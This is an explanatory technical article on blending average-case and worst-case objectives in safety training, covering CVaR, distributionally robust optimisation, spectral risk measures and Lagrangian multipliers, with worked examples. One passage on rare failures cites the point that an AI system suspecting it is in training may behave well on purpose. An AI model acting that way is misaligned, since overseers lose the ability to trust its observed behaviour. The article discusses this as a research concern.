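# Combining average-case and worst-case safety objectives in one training signal

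## What average-case and worst-case objectives ask of a model

Training a machine-learning model means scoring its behaviour on many cases and adjusting it to improve the scores. Designers of safety training must decide how to combine those scores into one number. An average-case objective is a loss or cost averaged over the cases the model is likely to meet. A worst-case objective is the largest loss or cost over some stated set of cases, inputs, environments or distributions. The two can rank the same pair of models in opposite orders. Each has a serious fault on its own, and researchers have developed several ways of training on both at once.

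### How a training signal works

A neural network computes its output from its input using many adjustable numbers, called parameters and written together as θ. For a training case x, the loss ℓ(x; θ) is a number that increases as the output gets worse. The gradient of the loss contains one number per parameter, which is the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Each training step adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and training consists of thousands or millions of these steps.

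A full pass over the data for every step would cost too much, so the program draws a batch of n cases and works with their average loss:

L(θ) = (1/n) · [ℓ(x₁; θ) + … + ℓ(xₙ; θ)]

The gradient of the average loss over a batch is the average of the gradients for the individual cases. In a batch of 1,000, one disastrous case therefore has a thousandth of the weight, and a type of failure that occurs once in a million cases is absent from about 999 batches in every 1,000. If the objective is instead the largest loss in the batch, the gradient is that of the single worst case (ties aside), and the other 999 cases have no effect on the step. Much of the difficulty in combining the two objectives comes from this difference.

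Reinforcement learning extends the scheme to models that act over many steps, such as a robot controller. A model's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions, and an episode is one complete run. At each step, the model receives a reward, a number for how good the situation is. OpenAI's introductory page *Part 1* gives the standard goal as finding the policy with the highest expected return, meaning total reward. "Expected" means averaged over randomness in the policy and the environment, so the standard goal is an average-case objective even without a safety objective.

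Harm is usually measured separately from reward. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) uses c for the safety cost of a step, which is zero or positive, and C for the sum of these costs over an episode. The usual requirement is that the expected value of C not exceed a budget d. In the paper's simulated robot tasks, a step has a cost of 1 if, for instance, the robot exceeds a speed limit. An episode lasts up to 1,000 steps, and the budget is 25.

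The best-known form of reinforcement learning for language models is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which replaces hand-written reward functions with learned models of human preference (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the process into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences between responses and train a reward model to predict them. Finally, the language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and the developers adjust the language model towards higher scores. The language model is the policy, and in the simplest set-up each response is an episode. Lambert warns that the reward is at best a proxy for the real objective, which makes it easy to over-optimise. A developer who wants a separate safety cost can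 train a cost model on judgements of how harmful each response is.

### What an average hides and a maximum ignores

Suppose two models face the same ten equally likely cases. Model A has a loss of 1 in nine of them and 11 in the tenth, while model B has a loss of 3 in all ten.

| Model | Cost in each of nine cases | Cost in the tenth | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 11 | 2 | 11 |
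| B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A has a lower average cost than B but a higher maximum, so which model is better depends on the measure. Neither measure shows how the cost is spread across cases. A's average would be the same if it had a cost of 2 in every case, or no cost in nine cases and 20 in the tenth. B's maximum would be the same if it had no cost in nine cases and 3 in the tenth, although its average would be a tenth as high.

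Whether B is the right choice depends on what the tenth case is. If it is a crash, many people would accept an extra cost of 2 in each of the other nine cases to make it less severe. If it is a labelling error, and A's true cost there is 1, then by minimizing the maximum cost the developer has chosen a model whose cost is three times A's in every case.

Tetteh and Fleming illustrate the fault in averages with an example close to model A. A policy has no safety cost in 90 of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten. Its mean cost of 10 is well within the budget of 25, but one episode in ten costs four times the budget. They also looked for the effect on three simulated navigation tasks, running policies from five standard algorithms for 100 episodes each and averaging the ten most costly episodes. These averages were between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. In eight of the nine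 pairings of algorithm and task, the mean cost was over budget too, so the mean did not hide the problem. The exception was constrained policy optimisation, whose mean cost of 19 was within budget while its worst tenth of episodes averaged 139. It also hardly did the task, earning a return of 2.9 when three of the other algorithms earned about 25.

Concern about rare failures in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems act as their designers intend, predates these measurements. In the late 2010s, the researcher Paul Christiano argued that such failures matter because a powerful system might do irreversible damage in a single failure. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, a post that builds on Christiano's proposals, starts from his two demands that a model always behave acceptably and that it earn a high reward on average. The first demand is deliberately modest, since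 honest mistakes count as acceptable, and so does failing to do anything interesting.

Developers could include acceptability in the loss. According to the post, any safe system will probably do something like this, but the result is only an average-case guarantee, and it holds only while deployment resembles training. The post uses a simple model to show how weak this guarantee is. Suppose a model has behaved acceptably in all n steps of training, each step carries the same unknown chance of failure independently of the rest, and every value of that chance was equally plausible beforehand. The probability of at least one unacceptable act in m steps of deployment is then m/(n + m + 1). This is about one half if deployment has as many steps as training, and about 1% if it has a hundredth as many.

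The next step is to search for the bad inputs and train on any that turn up, but the search may find none. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gives the example of an engineering assistant that must never suggest, say, a doomsday device. If such a suggestion is rare enough, billions of sampled inputs may not produce one, and a system that suspects it is in training may behave well on purpose. ARC would rather estimate the probability of catastrophe from the structure of the network, without needing an example. A separate account of ARC's research describes developers training the model until the estimate is acceptably small. This probability is the average of a score that is 1 for a catastrophe and 0 for anything else, so an average can in principle express the concern. The difficulty is measuring it, and when ARC described its methods, they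 had not yet beaten baselines that rely on sampling.

A maximum has the opposite fault, since it depends entirely on the most extreme case, however odd that case is. In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) argue that adversarial training, which prepares a classifier for the most damaging small change to each input, tends to overcompensate for rare events because it does not differentiate between possible changes. As a result, they argue, the classifier loses nominal performance, its accuracy under ordinary conditions. The maximum is also hard to compute for modern networks.

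Ball and Kattwinkel (2024), in *Robust Robustness*, find a related weakness in economic mechanisms (sets of rules, such as those of an auction) designed to give the best guaranteed payoff over a set of possible distributions. Many of the optimal designs in the literature fit degenerate worst-case distributions so closely that the guarantee can fail under distributions just outside the set. This result bears on neural networks only by analogy. Still, a worst-case objective gives protection over the specified set, and it would be unwise to assume much protection just outside it.

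### Four kinds of worst case

Researchers use "worst case" for at least four different quantities.

The most familiar worst case in image classification is the worst perturbed input. An attacker changes an input x by some amount δ from an allowed set, for instance by altering every pixel slightly, and the objective uses the loss from the most damaging change. Robey and colleagues write this objective as the expected value, over the data, of the maximum loss at x + δ across all allowed δ. Because the maximum is taken for each image before averaging, each image gets its own worst change, but an unusual image has no more weight than any other.

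Even without an attacker, chance makes some of a model's episodes worse than others while the policy and the environment stay the same. Tetteh and Fleming measure these worst outcomes with conditional value at risk (CVaR), in their case the average over the worst tenth of episodes.

A worst-case objective can also compare groups of data, such as patients from different hospitals or requests in different languages. It averages the loss within each group and takes the highest average. One terrible result among ten thousand patients at a hospital barely changes that hospital's average, but a hospital with poor results throughout can determine the objective, however few patients it has.

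When the worst case is taken over environments or reward functions, the developer does not know how the world will respond to the model or what people want from it. The developer specifies a set of possibilities, called an ambiguity set, and takes the highest expected loss across it. Such guarantees look hard to get when the reward is learned from data. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* studies the pipeline in which developers fit a reward model to a dataset and then optimise a policy against it, and its results rule out a worst-case safety guarantee in many reasonable settings, perhaps most. This may be one reason jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training, are so hard to eliminate. The paper presents its results as only weak evidence that basic alignment techniques are not ready for high-stakes use.

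The ten cases in the running example could be ten perturbations of one image, ten episodes, ten groups or ten environments. The arithmetic would be the same, but a good result on one of these does not guarantee a good result on another. For example, a classifier might misclassify every image from one rare group, which makes up 1% of the data, and classify every other image correctly under any allowed perturbation. If each error counts as 1, its average loss under the worst perturbations is only 0.01, but its worst-group loss is 1, the highest possible.

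Tail results are specific to an environment. Tetteh and Fleming ran one algorithm with fixed settings on a navigation task with different numbers of hazards. The average cost of the worst tenth of episodes rose from 40.9 with one hazard to 82.3 with four and 176.9 with eight, while the return stayed near 27. They had only one training run per hazard count, and the run with two hazards broke the pattern, so the numbers are suggestive at most. Two measurements of the same tail can also differ, because a training algorithm may estimate future cost from a given state, with later costs discounted, whereas a test adds up the full cost of whole episodes. Tetteh and Fleming call such quantities related "but not interchangeable".

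### Joining the two objectives

There are three basic ways to train on both. Developers can add the objectives with a mixing weight w between 0 and 1, and minimise

(1 − w) × average + w × maximum.

Model A then scores 2 + 9w and model B scores 3 for every w, so the choice switches from A to B as w rises past 1/9. This threshold depends on the numbers in the table and would change with them, so it doesn't represent anyone's view about safety.

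A developer can instead make one objective a constraint on the other, for example by minimising average harm among models whose largest harm stays within a budget. A budget of 5 leaves only B, while a budget of 12 admits both models and selects A for its lower average. Christiano's pairing has this form, since it maximises average reward subject to the constraint that behaviour is acceptable. The constraint can also apply to an average, as in the budget on expected safety cost. Training programs often enforce the constraint through a penalty whose weight, called the multiplier, rises while the model is over budget. The budget is in the same units as the harm, so it is probably easier to argue about than a mixing weight.

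The remaining option is a single measure between the average and the maximum. CVaR is one, since it equals the average when it covers all cases and approaches the maximum as it narrows to the very worst ones. Robey and colleagues propose another for perturbed inputs, which requires a classifier to withstand all but a small fraction ρ of perturbations. With ρ at 1%, a perturbation that makes up less than 1% of the possibilities can no longer determine the loss on its own.

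## Objectives that lie between the mean and the maximum

Most objectives between an average and a maximum follow one recipe. They keep the average but let the weights on the cases shift towards the bad ones, within a limit. Suppose case i has loss ℓᵢ and makes up a share pᵢ of the cases the model is likely to meet. Choose new weights qᵢ, none of them negative and together adding up to 1, and compute the reweighted average

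q₁ℓ₁ + q₂ℓ₂ + … + qₙℓₙ.

The objective is the largest value this sum can reach within the limit. If the limit permits only the original shares, the result is the ordinary average. With no limit, all the weight goes to the worst case and the result is the maximum.

*The Fundamental Quadrangle*, a set of lecture slides by Rockafellar (2010), gives a theorem that every coherent risk measure can be written using this recipe, as the largest reweighted average over some set of weights. Rockafellar calls this "customized" worst-case analysis. A coherent risk measure turns a spread of losses into one number and satisfies a short list of axioms. For example, a model whose loss is no higher in any case must never get a worse score, and doubling every loss must double the score.

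In the earlier example, model A has a loss of 1 in nine cases and 11 in the tenth. If the tenth case has weight q, A scores (1 − q) + 11q = 1 + 10q. Model B has a loss of 3 in every case, so it scores 3 whatever the weights. B therefore has the lower score once q exceeds 0.2, twice the tenth case's weight in the ordinary mean. The remaining question is how each objective can increase q.

### The weighted sum as contaminated data

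Suppose a developer trusts the training distribution P for most of deployment but thinks a share w of the cases could come from anywhere. The true distribution is then (1 − w)P + wR, where R is unknown. The average loss under this mixture is (1 − w) times the average under P plus w times the average under R. The worst possible R consists entirely of the worst case, so the largest value is

(1 − w) × average + w × maximum.

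This is exactly the weighted sum. Each case keeps at least 1 − w of its original share, and the remaining weight goes to the worst case. For model A, q is 0.1 + 0.9w, which gives the earlier score of 2 + 9w and the same switch to B at w = 1/9.

The identity lets us read the mixing weight as the fraction of deployment that could be arbitrary. A developer who would choose B is in effect allowing for that fraction to be more than about 11%, which colleagues can dispute. *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors* (Berger and Berliner, 1986) uses the same form for uncertainty about a prior distribution, with ε as the amount of error that seems possible. It also considers narrower kinds of contamination, such as those with a single peak. If the contamination has to be spread out, it cannot fall entirely on one freak case, so the resulting objective is milder than the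 maximum.

The statistician Peter Huber made this mixture central to robust statistics. His contamination model, as described in *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), assumes that a fixed fraction of the samples in a dataset comes from an arbitrary distribution. Huber wanted estimates that gross errors in the data could not ruin, so his methods limit the influence of extreme observations, whereas a safety designer who includes the maximum in a weighted sum increases it. If the worst case in a training set is a labelling error, it is better to limit its influence, as Huber did.

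The idea of compromising between average and worst case is older still. In *The Use of Previous Experience in Reaching Statistical Decisions*, Hodges and Lehmann (1952) proposed limiting how far a procedure's maximum risk may exceed the lowest achievable maximum, then choosing the procedure within that limit that has the lowest average risk under a guessed prior. They also gave a version that minimizes a weighted sum of the average and maximum risks. *Decision Theory Meets Linear Optimization Beyond Computation*, by Jansen, Augustin and Schollmeyer, restates this version with the weight on the average as the decision maker's degree of trust in the prior.

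Jansen and colleagues work through an example with three acts and four states. With trust of 0.35, the best policy is to randomize, taking the first act 80% of the time and the third act 20%. The third act has the highest expected utility and the second has the best guarantee. The first has neither, yet it gets most of the probability, so the solution to a blended problem need not be a blend of the two extreme solutions. They also show that the policy's score equals the best expected utility under one adjusted prior. In the example, the adjustment raises the probability of one state from 5% to about 66%.

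### CVaR and the cap on each case

The weighted sum puts a floor under every case's weight. CVaR at level α, the average cost of the worst α share of cases, puts a ceiling on it. The standard way to compute it comes from finance. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, who write the level as β = 1 − α, showed that

CVaR at level α = the minimum over t of { t + (1/α) × E[max(ℓ − t, 0)] },

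where E is the average over cases and t is a threshold. Raising t a little adds to the first term and takes away from the second, at a rate equal to the share of cases above t divided by α. The two effects balance when a share α of the cases lies above the threshold. At that point, which financiers call the value at risk, the second term is the average excess over t among the worst cases, and adding t back gives their average loss.

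For model A with α = 0.2, the worst fifth consists of two cases with losses of 11 and 1, so CVaR is 6. The formula gives the same value at t = 1, where 1 + 5 × 0.1 × 10 = 6, and higher values at t = 0 (10) and t = 2 (6.5). The value at risk is only 1 because it doesn't depend on how large the losses above it are. For any α between 0.1 and 1, the best threshold is still t = 1, and A's CVaR is 1 + 1/α. For α below 0.1, A's CVaR is 11. B has the lower CVaR when α is below 0.5.

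Some levels include only part of a case. For example, the worst 15% of ten cases is one and a half cases. The 1999 paper avoids this problem by assuming continuous losses. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) extended the theory to finite samples and lists of scenarios.

The formula is useful for training because an optimizer can adjust θ and t together without first identifying the tail cases. If the loss is convex in the parameters, the joint problem is also convex, so any local minimum is a global one. Neural network losses are not convex, but the gradient with respect to θ is still simple. Cases below the threshold contribute nothing, and the others count 1/α times as much as in an ordinary average.

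In its dual form, CVaR is the highest average loss that any reweighting of the cases can produce when no case's weight exceeds 1/α times its original share. The worst reweighting gives the highest-loss cases as much weight as the cap allows before moving on to the others. In model A, the tenth case gets weight q = 0.1/α, so the weighted average loss, 1 + 10q, is again 1 + 1/α.

A weighted sum of the mean and the maximum can give a rare disaster far more weight than CVaR does. If a catastrophe is the worst case and occurs once in a million cases, the weighted sum gives it a weight of at least w, the weight placed on the maximum, while CVaR at level 0.1 gives it at most one part in 100,000. A developer who fears a single catastrophe should therefore probably not rely on CVaR at an ordinary level. A developer who distrusts the data should be wary of the maximum.

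An objective can limit each case's weight from both below and above. Liang and Yu (2026), in *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees*, minimise (1 − w) × average + w × CVaR, which keeps every case's weight between 1 − w and 1 − w + w/α times its share. They use this objective to steer diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, without retraining them. The search for t is convex if the way of sampling images is fixed. It may not be convex if the sampling adapts to each t under a penalty for departing from the original model, so Liang and Yu add a quadratic term before searching. In their image experiments, results in the tail improved while the average stayed competitive.

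A related hybrid lets the adversary move up to a share r of the total weight between cases, a limit statisticians call a total-variation ball. The adversary does the most harm by moving weight from the mildest cases to the worst, which gives (1 − r) × CVaR at level 1 − r, plus r × maximum. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* credits such results to earlier work on sets that exclude cases absent from the original distribution. Model A scores 2 + 10r, slightly more than its 2 + 9w under contamination, because contamination removes weight from every case in proportion, including the bad one.

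### Exponential weights and variance penalties

A limit can also apply to the overall distance between the new weights and the old. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D(q‖p) = q₁ log(q₁/p₁) + … + qₙ log(qₙ/pₙ),

is zero when the two sets of weights agree and grows as they separate. Moving the tenth case from 10% to 55% of the weight costs about 0.63, and moving it to 100% costs log 10, about 2.3. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) over a KL ball of radius r minimises the worst expected loss among all weights with D(q‖p) ≤ r. The ball is the ambiguity set. Robust Markov decision processes, which model uncertainty about how an environment behaves, use sets of the same kind.

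*Stochastic Re-weighted Gradient Descent via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023) proves that this problem has a simple equivalent. The proof first replaces the limit with a price τ on divergence, so that for each τ the adversary maximises

q₁ℓ₁ + … + qₙℓₙ − τ(D(q‖p) − r).

Because this expression is concave in the weights q and linear in τ, the order of maximising and minimising does not matter, and minimising over τ afterwards recovers the original problem. Setting the derivative for each qᵢ to zero, with the weights required to add up to 1, gives weights proportional to pᵢ × exp(ℓᵢ/τ). Substituting them back leaves

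the minimum over τ of { τ log(p₁ exp(ℓ₁/τ) + … + pₙ exp(ℓₙ/τ)) + τr }.

The part before the final τr term is the log-sum-exp objective with temperature τ. This objective is close to the average when τ is high and close to the maximum when τ is low.

Many developers fix τ and drop r, which turns the limit into a penalty. *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (2021) derives this version with t = 1/τ. *Improved Stochastic Optimization of LogSumExp* (2025) uses the same penalised problem with a modified divergence. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026) apply the form with a radius to language models in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, and adjust the temperature during training.

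With a fixed temperature τ, where log-sum-exp falls between the mean and the maximum depends on the scale of the losses. If every loss is multiplied by ten, CVaR rises tenfold and its weights stay the same, but log-sum-exp at the same τ moves much closer to the maximum. Rockafellar therefore places log-sum-exp in an extended class of coherent measures that does not require the scaling axiom, and pairs it with an entropy penalty. A developer who switches to a cost model with a different scale has to reset the temperature.

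The chi-squared divergence, the sum of (qᵢ − pᵢ)²/pᵢ, leads to more familiar statistics. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the worst expected loss over a chi-squared ball of radius r is

average + √r × standard deviation,

as long as the weights that achieve it are all non-negative. If the adversary instead pays a price κ per unit of divergence, the result is the average plus the variance divided by 4κ, a variance penalty. Model A's standard deviation is 3, so it scores 2 + 3√r over the ball, and B wins once r passes 1/9. (The match with the threshold for w is an accident of the numbers.)

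For small ambiguity sets, the choice among smooth divergences hardly matters. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) shows that for all of them, including KL, the sensitivity of the worst-case cost to a small increase in the set's size is the standard deviation of the cost. Rockafellar and Uryasev prove that CVaR also depends on the standard deviation if losses are normally distributed, since it then equals the average plus a fixed multiple of the standard deviation. But a normal distribution does not describe rare disasters, so this result offers little reassurance about safety.

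Negative weights can cause an objective to rank a worse model ahead of a better one. When the objective is the average loss plus four standard deviations, model A scores 2 + 12 = 14, and a model with a loss of 11 in all ten cases scores 11. The second model gets the better score, although A is better in nine cases and no worse in the tenth. The implied weights on A's nine good cases are negative, so raising their losses slightly would improve A's score. Rockafellar's slides list the average plus a multiple of the standard deviation as a measure that is not coherent, and the coherence axioms rule out this kind of failure.

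### Weights that depend on rank

Spectral risk measures let the designer draw the weights directly. Sort the cases from mildest to worst, and let Q(u) be the loss at position u, where u runs from 0 to 1. This function gives the quantiles of the loss. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, define a spectral risk measure as

∫ φ(u) Q(u) du, taken from 0 to 1,

where the weighting function φ is never negative, never decreases and has a total area of 1. Since φ cannot decrease, a worse case never counts for less than a milder one of the same size. A flat φ gives the mean. CVaR at level α has φ equal to zero up to 1 − α and to 1/α after that. The blend that Liang and Yu use is a staircase with two levels, and a weighted sum with the maximum is the limit of a flat line with an ever narrower spike at the end.

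Many smoother weightings are also possible. With φ(u) = 2u, the top tenth of cases gets 19% of the weight and model A scores 2.9, slightly better than B. With φ(u) = 3u², the top tenth gets about 27% and A scores 3.71, worse than B. Chittepu and colleagues apply such weightings to the harm scores of a language model's responses. A medical product might need more weight on the tail than a general assistant.

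Log-sum-exp is not a spectral measure, because its weights depend on the sizes of the losses as well as their order. If the tenth case's loss rose from 11 to 20, its weight would rise under log-sum-exp but stay the same under any spectral measure.

### Equal scores, different training steps

For all these objectives, the gradient is the average of the cases' gradients under the worst weights. Two objectives can therefore give a model nearly the same score but train it differently, because they weight the cases differently. An equal mix of the average and the maximum gives model A a score of 6.5 and puts 55% of the weight on the tenth case. Log-sum-exp at temperature 2 gives a score of 2 × log(0.9 × exp(0.5) + 0.1 × exp(5.5)) = 6.51, but puts 94% of the weight on that case.

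| Objective | B scores lower when | Setting at which A scores about 6.5 | Weight on the tenth case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, w on the maximum | w > 1/9 | w = 0.5 | 55% |
| CVaR at level α | α < 0.5 | α = 0.18 | 55% |
| Total-variation ball, radius r | r > 0.1 | r = 0.45 | 55% |
| Chi-squared ball, radius r | r > 1/9 | r = 2.25 | 55% |
| KL ball, radius r | r > 0.044 | r = 0.63 | 55% |
| Log-sum-exp, temperature τ | τ < 6.6 | τ = 2 | 94% |

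The log-sum-exp row differs from the others because it uses a penalty instead of a hard limit on the weights. With a hard limit, the score is the reweighted average itself, so a score of 6.5 means q must be 0.55 in this example. Log-sum-exp subtracts a penalty for divergence from the reweighted average. At τ = 2, that average is about 10.4 and the penalty is 3.9, which gives a score of about 6.5. Someone who tuned the two objectives to report equal losses would still get quite different training runs.

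Log-sum-exp gives the worst case less weight as training reduces its loss. At temperature 2, the tenth case's weight falls to 45% when its loss drops from 11 to 5, and to 23% when its loss reaches 3. The even sum keeps that weight at 55% until another case becomes the worst, when the extra weight shifts abruptly to that case. A developer may want the weight to fall as the problem shrinks, but a temperature that suits the start of training can be too high by the end.

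### What a weighted sum cannot reach

Suppose training can also produce model C, with a loss of 2 in nine cases and 8 in the tenth. Its average is 2.6 and its maximum is 8. A has the best average, B has the best maximum, and C is between them on both measures. All three models are on the Pareto front, the set of models for which no available alternative improves one objective without worsening the other.

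C never has the lowest weighted sum of average and maximum. Its score is 2.6 + 5.4w, which is lower than A's 2 + 9w only when w is above 1/6, and lower than B's 3 only when w is below 2/27 (about 0.07), so it can't beat both at once. On a graph of maximum against average, C lies above the straight line from A to B, in a dent in the front. Minimising a weighted sum amounts to sliding a straight line towards the models until it touches one, and a straight line can't touch the inside of a dent. A developer who raises w gradually will see the choice jump from A to B and may conclude that nothing lies between them.

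A constraint that the maximum be at most 9 selects C, because C has the lowest average among the models that satisfy it. However, a constraint gives no credit for a maximum far below the limit, and if the developer sets the limit at 2, no model qualifies. If the developer enforces the constraint through a penalty with a fixed multiplier, the objective is equivalent to a weighted sum and misses C for the same reason.

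Curved objectives can also select a point in a dent. In this example, CVaR and the ball-based objectives in the table do not select C, but log-sum-exp does for temperatures between about 5.4 and 7.3. At τ = 6, the scores are 3.14 for A, 3 for B and 2.95 for C.

Randomising between models also avoids the problem, and it makes the constrained and weighted forms of Hodges and Lehmann's criterion agree. If a system uses A 40% of the time and B 60% of the time, its average loss is 2.6, the same as C's, and its expected loss in the tenth case is 6.2, better than C's 8. Whether this is an improvement depends on the harm. In the tenth case the system still has a 40% chance of a loss of 11, so if any loss above 9 means a death, C is better.

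### Safety against most perturbations

In 2022, Robey and colleagues proposed probabilistic robustness, which replaces the maximum loss over perturbations of an image with a high quantile of the loss. For each image, the method draws perturbations at random from the allowed set, for instance uniformly, and finds the smallest number u such that the loss exceeds u for at most a share ρ of them. The objective is the average of u over all images. When ρ is zero, this is essentially the loss under the worst perturbation, and when ρ is one half and the distribution is symmetric, it is close to the average loss under random noise.

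Robey and colleagues argued against log-sum-exp on the practical grounds that its gradient becomes unstable at low temperatures when training deep networks, and that the temperature has no clear relation to how robust the resulting classifier is. The tolerance ρ, by contrast, has a plain meaning.

A quantile is hard to minimise, however, so the algorithm minimises its tightest convex upper bound, CVaR at level ρ. For each image in a batch, it draws a set of random perturbations and takes a few gradient steps to set the threshold t. It then updates the network using only the perturbations whose loss exceeds t. The method needs considerably less compute than adversarial training because it doesn't search for the worst perturbation.

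Replacing the quantile objective with CVaR can change which model wins. If the ten cases are ten perturbations of one image and ρ is 0.2, the quantile objective gives A a score of 1 and B a score of 3, so A wins. A's score would still be 1 if its tenth loss were a million. CVaR gives A a score of 6, so B wins. CVaR is arguably the better objective for safety, since it depends on how bad the perturbations ignored by the quantile objective are.

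Two theorems supported the proposal. One concerns linear classifiers for two classes of normally distributed data in d dimensions, with perturbations from a ball around each input. For any fixed ρ above zero and up to one half, the gap between the best probabilistically robust error and the best ordinary error shrinks at least as fast as 1/√d. It shrinks because nearly every random direction in a high-dimensional ball is almost at right angles to the direction that leads to the decision boundary. At ρ = 0 the gap need not shrink, because an attacker would choose the direction that leads to the boundary.

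The other theorem is about the number of training samples. For any small ρ₀, there is a set of classifiers for which full robustness needs a number of samples that grows with log(1/ρ₀), while any tolerance between ρ₀ and 1 − ρ₀ needs only a constant number, as ordinary training does. The set depends on ρ₀, so the theorem shows that such problems exist but not how common they are.

In the experiments on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, a perturbation could change each pixel value by up to 8/255 of its range. The "99% robust" column gives the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly under at least 99% of random perturbations. The last column gives accuracy against an attack that uses the gradient to find a damaging perturbation.

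| Training method | Accuracy on clean images | 99% robust | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38 | 79.17 | 1.25 |
| Tilted (log-sum-exp) | 93.19 | 76.46 | 8.93 |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 84.38 | 82.32 | 47.07 |
| Adversarial (DALE) | 84.83 | 82.90 | 50.02 |
| Probabilistically robust | 93.82 | 88.55 | 0.71 |

As intended, the new method kept nearly all the accuracy of ordinary training and beat the best rival on random perturbations by 5.65 percentage points. It gave no protection against an attacker, doing slightly worse than ordinary training. Robey and colleagues also show that smaller values of ρ raise adversarial accuracy but lower clean accuracy, so the table reflects only one setting of ρ.

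The new method's trade-off looks poor on the two other datasets, where anyone even mildly concerned about attackers would have preferred adversarial training. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, DALE was 1.15 points behind the new method on clean images and 2.55 points behind on the 99% measure, but 49 points ahead under attack. On handwritten digits, PGD training was at most 0.2 points behind on the first two measures and 68 points ahead under attack.

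Robey's doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024), includes this work and a later chapter that minimises a quantile of risk across domains (different sources of data). The thesis then turns to jailbreaks of language models. Treating the next domain as a random draw is at least a reasonable approximation, but a similar assumption is much harder to defend for a user who keeps rewriting a prompt until one version works.

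## Expected-cost constraints and multipliers that adjust themselves

With an expected-cost constraint, the developer sets a limit on average harm, and the training program finds the weight on harm by trial and error. Researchers used this method on simulated robots for years before applying it to language models in 2023. Most later disputes concern how to handle the bad cases that an average can hide.

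### The constrained problem and its multiplier

A Markov decision process describes a task by its states, the actions available, the reward for each step and the probabilities of the next state. A constrained Markov decision process adds one or more cost functions, each with a limit. With a single cost and a budget d, let J(π) be the expected return of a policy π and J_C(π) its expected total cost. The problem is to

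maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

The Lagrangian combines the two with a multiplier λ that is never negative:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d).

Suppose an opponent sees the policy and then sets λ to make L as small as possible. If the policy is over budget, the opponent can lower L without limit by raising λ. If it is under budget, the opponent's best choice is λ = 0, which leaves only the return. The best policy against this opponent therefore solves the constrained problem. Training programs reverse the order by improving the policy for the current λ and then adjusting λ. This is justified only if both orders lead to the same value, a property called strong duality.

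Suppose a robot has a fast policy with return 10 and cost 50, a slow one with return 6 and cost 10, and a budget of 25. The best choice is to randomise, using the fast policy in 37.5% of episodes, which gives an expected cost of exactly 25 and an expected return of 7.5. At λ = 0.1, the fast policy scores 10 − 0.1 × 25 = 7.5 and the slow one scores 6 + 0.1 × 15 = 7.5. No other λ gives a lower maximum, so the two orders of optimisation give the same value. They agree because randomising makes the set of achievable return and cost pairs convex, and because some policy has a cost strictly below the budget (Slater's condition). Paternain and colleagues showed in 2019 that constrained reinforcement learning has no duality gap in this ideal setting. A neural network can represent only some policies, so a gap may reappear in practice.

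Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, set out one round of training as follows.

1. Run the current policy and record the rewards and costs.
2. Estimate J_C from the recorded costs and set λ to max(0, λ + K(J_C − d)), where K is a small step size.
3. Update two critics, networks that predict future reward and future cost. They are separate because λ can change quickly, and a critic trained on the combined score would soon be out of date.
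4. Adjust the policy along the gradient of (J − λJ_C)/(1 + λ).

With K = 0.01, a round at cost 50 raises the robot's λ by 0.25 and a round at cost 10 lowers it by 0.15. Dividing by 1 + λ stops a large multiplier from causing huge, destabilising steps. It also gives reward a weight of 1/(1 + λ) and cost a weight of λ/(1 + λ). At λ = 1 they count equally, and at λ = 9 the cost has 90% of the weight.

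### Why the multiplier oscillates

A perfect learner in the robot example would keep switching between the fast and slow policies. When λ is below 0.1, the fast policy is best, which puts the robot over budget and raises λ. When λ is above 0.1, the slow policy is best and λ falls. Each fast round raises λ by 25K and each slow round lowers it by 15K, so over a long run 37.5% of the rounds are fast. The average over rounds is exactly the optimal mixture, but the developer deploys the model from a single round. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) argues that the same problem affects language models, because the guarantees hold only on average and averaging the policies of a large model is not feasible.

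Real learners take time to respond to changes in the multiplier λ. Because λ is a running total of how far the cost has exceeded the budget, it keeps growing while the cost is too high and peaks just as the cost returns to the budget. The strong penalty then pushes the cost well below the budget, λ shrinks, and optimizing for reward pushes the cost up again.

Stooke and colleagues start from an analysis that Platt and Barr published in 1988. To minimise f(x) subject to g(x) = 0, let x move downhill on f + λg while λ grows at the rate αg. Differentiating the equation for x and substituting the one for λ gives

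x″ + Ax′ + αg(x)∇g(x) = 0, where A = ∇²f + λ∇²g.

This resembles the equation for a weight on a spring, with α as the stiffness and A as the friction. The swings die out if A is positive definite, but this is not guaranteed for a neural network's loss surface.

Engineers would recognise the standard update as integral control, which reacts only to accumulated error. Stooke and colleagues replaced it with the proportional–integral–derivative (PID) rule found in many industrial controllers:

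λ = max(0, K_P × Δ + K_I × I + K_D × ∂).

Δ is the current excess cost, J_C − d, I is its running total (never below zero), and ∂ is the rise in cost since the last round, or zero if the cost fell. The proportional term acts at once and disappears as soon as the excess does. It adds a friction term, β∇g∇gᵀ, to the spring equation, and this term is never negative. The derivative term raises the penalty while the cost is still rising toward the limit. Setting K_P and K_D to zero gives the ordinary method.

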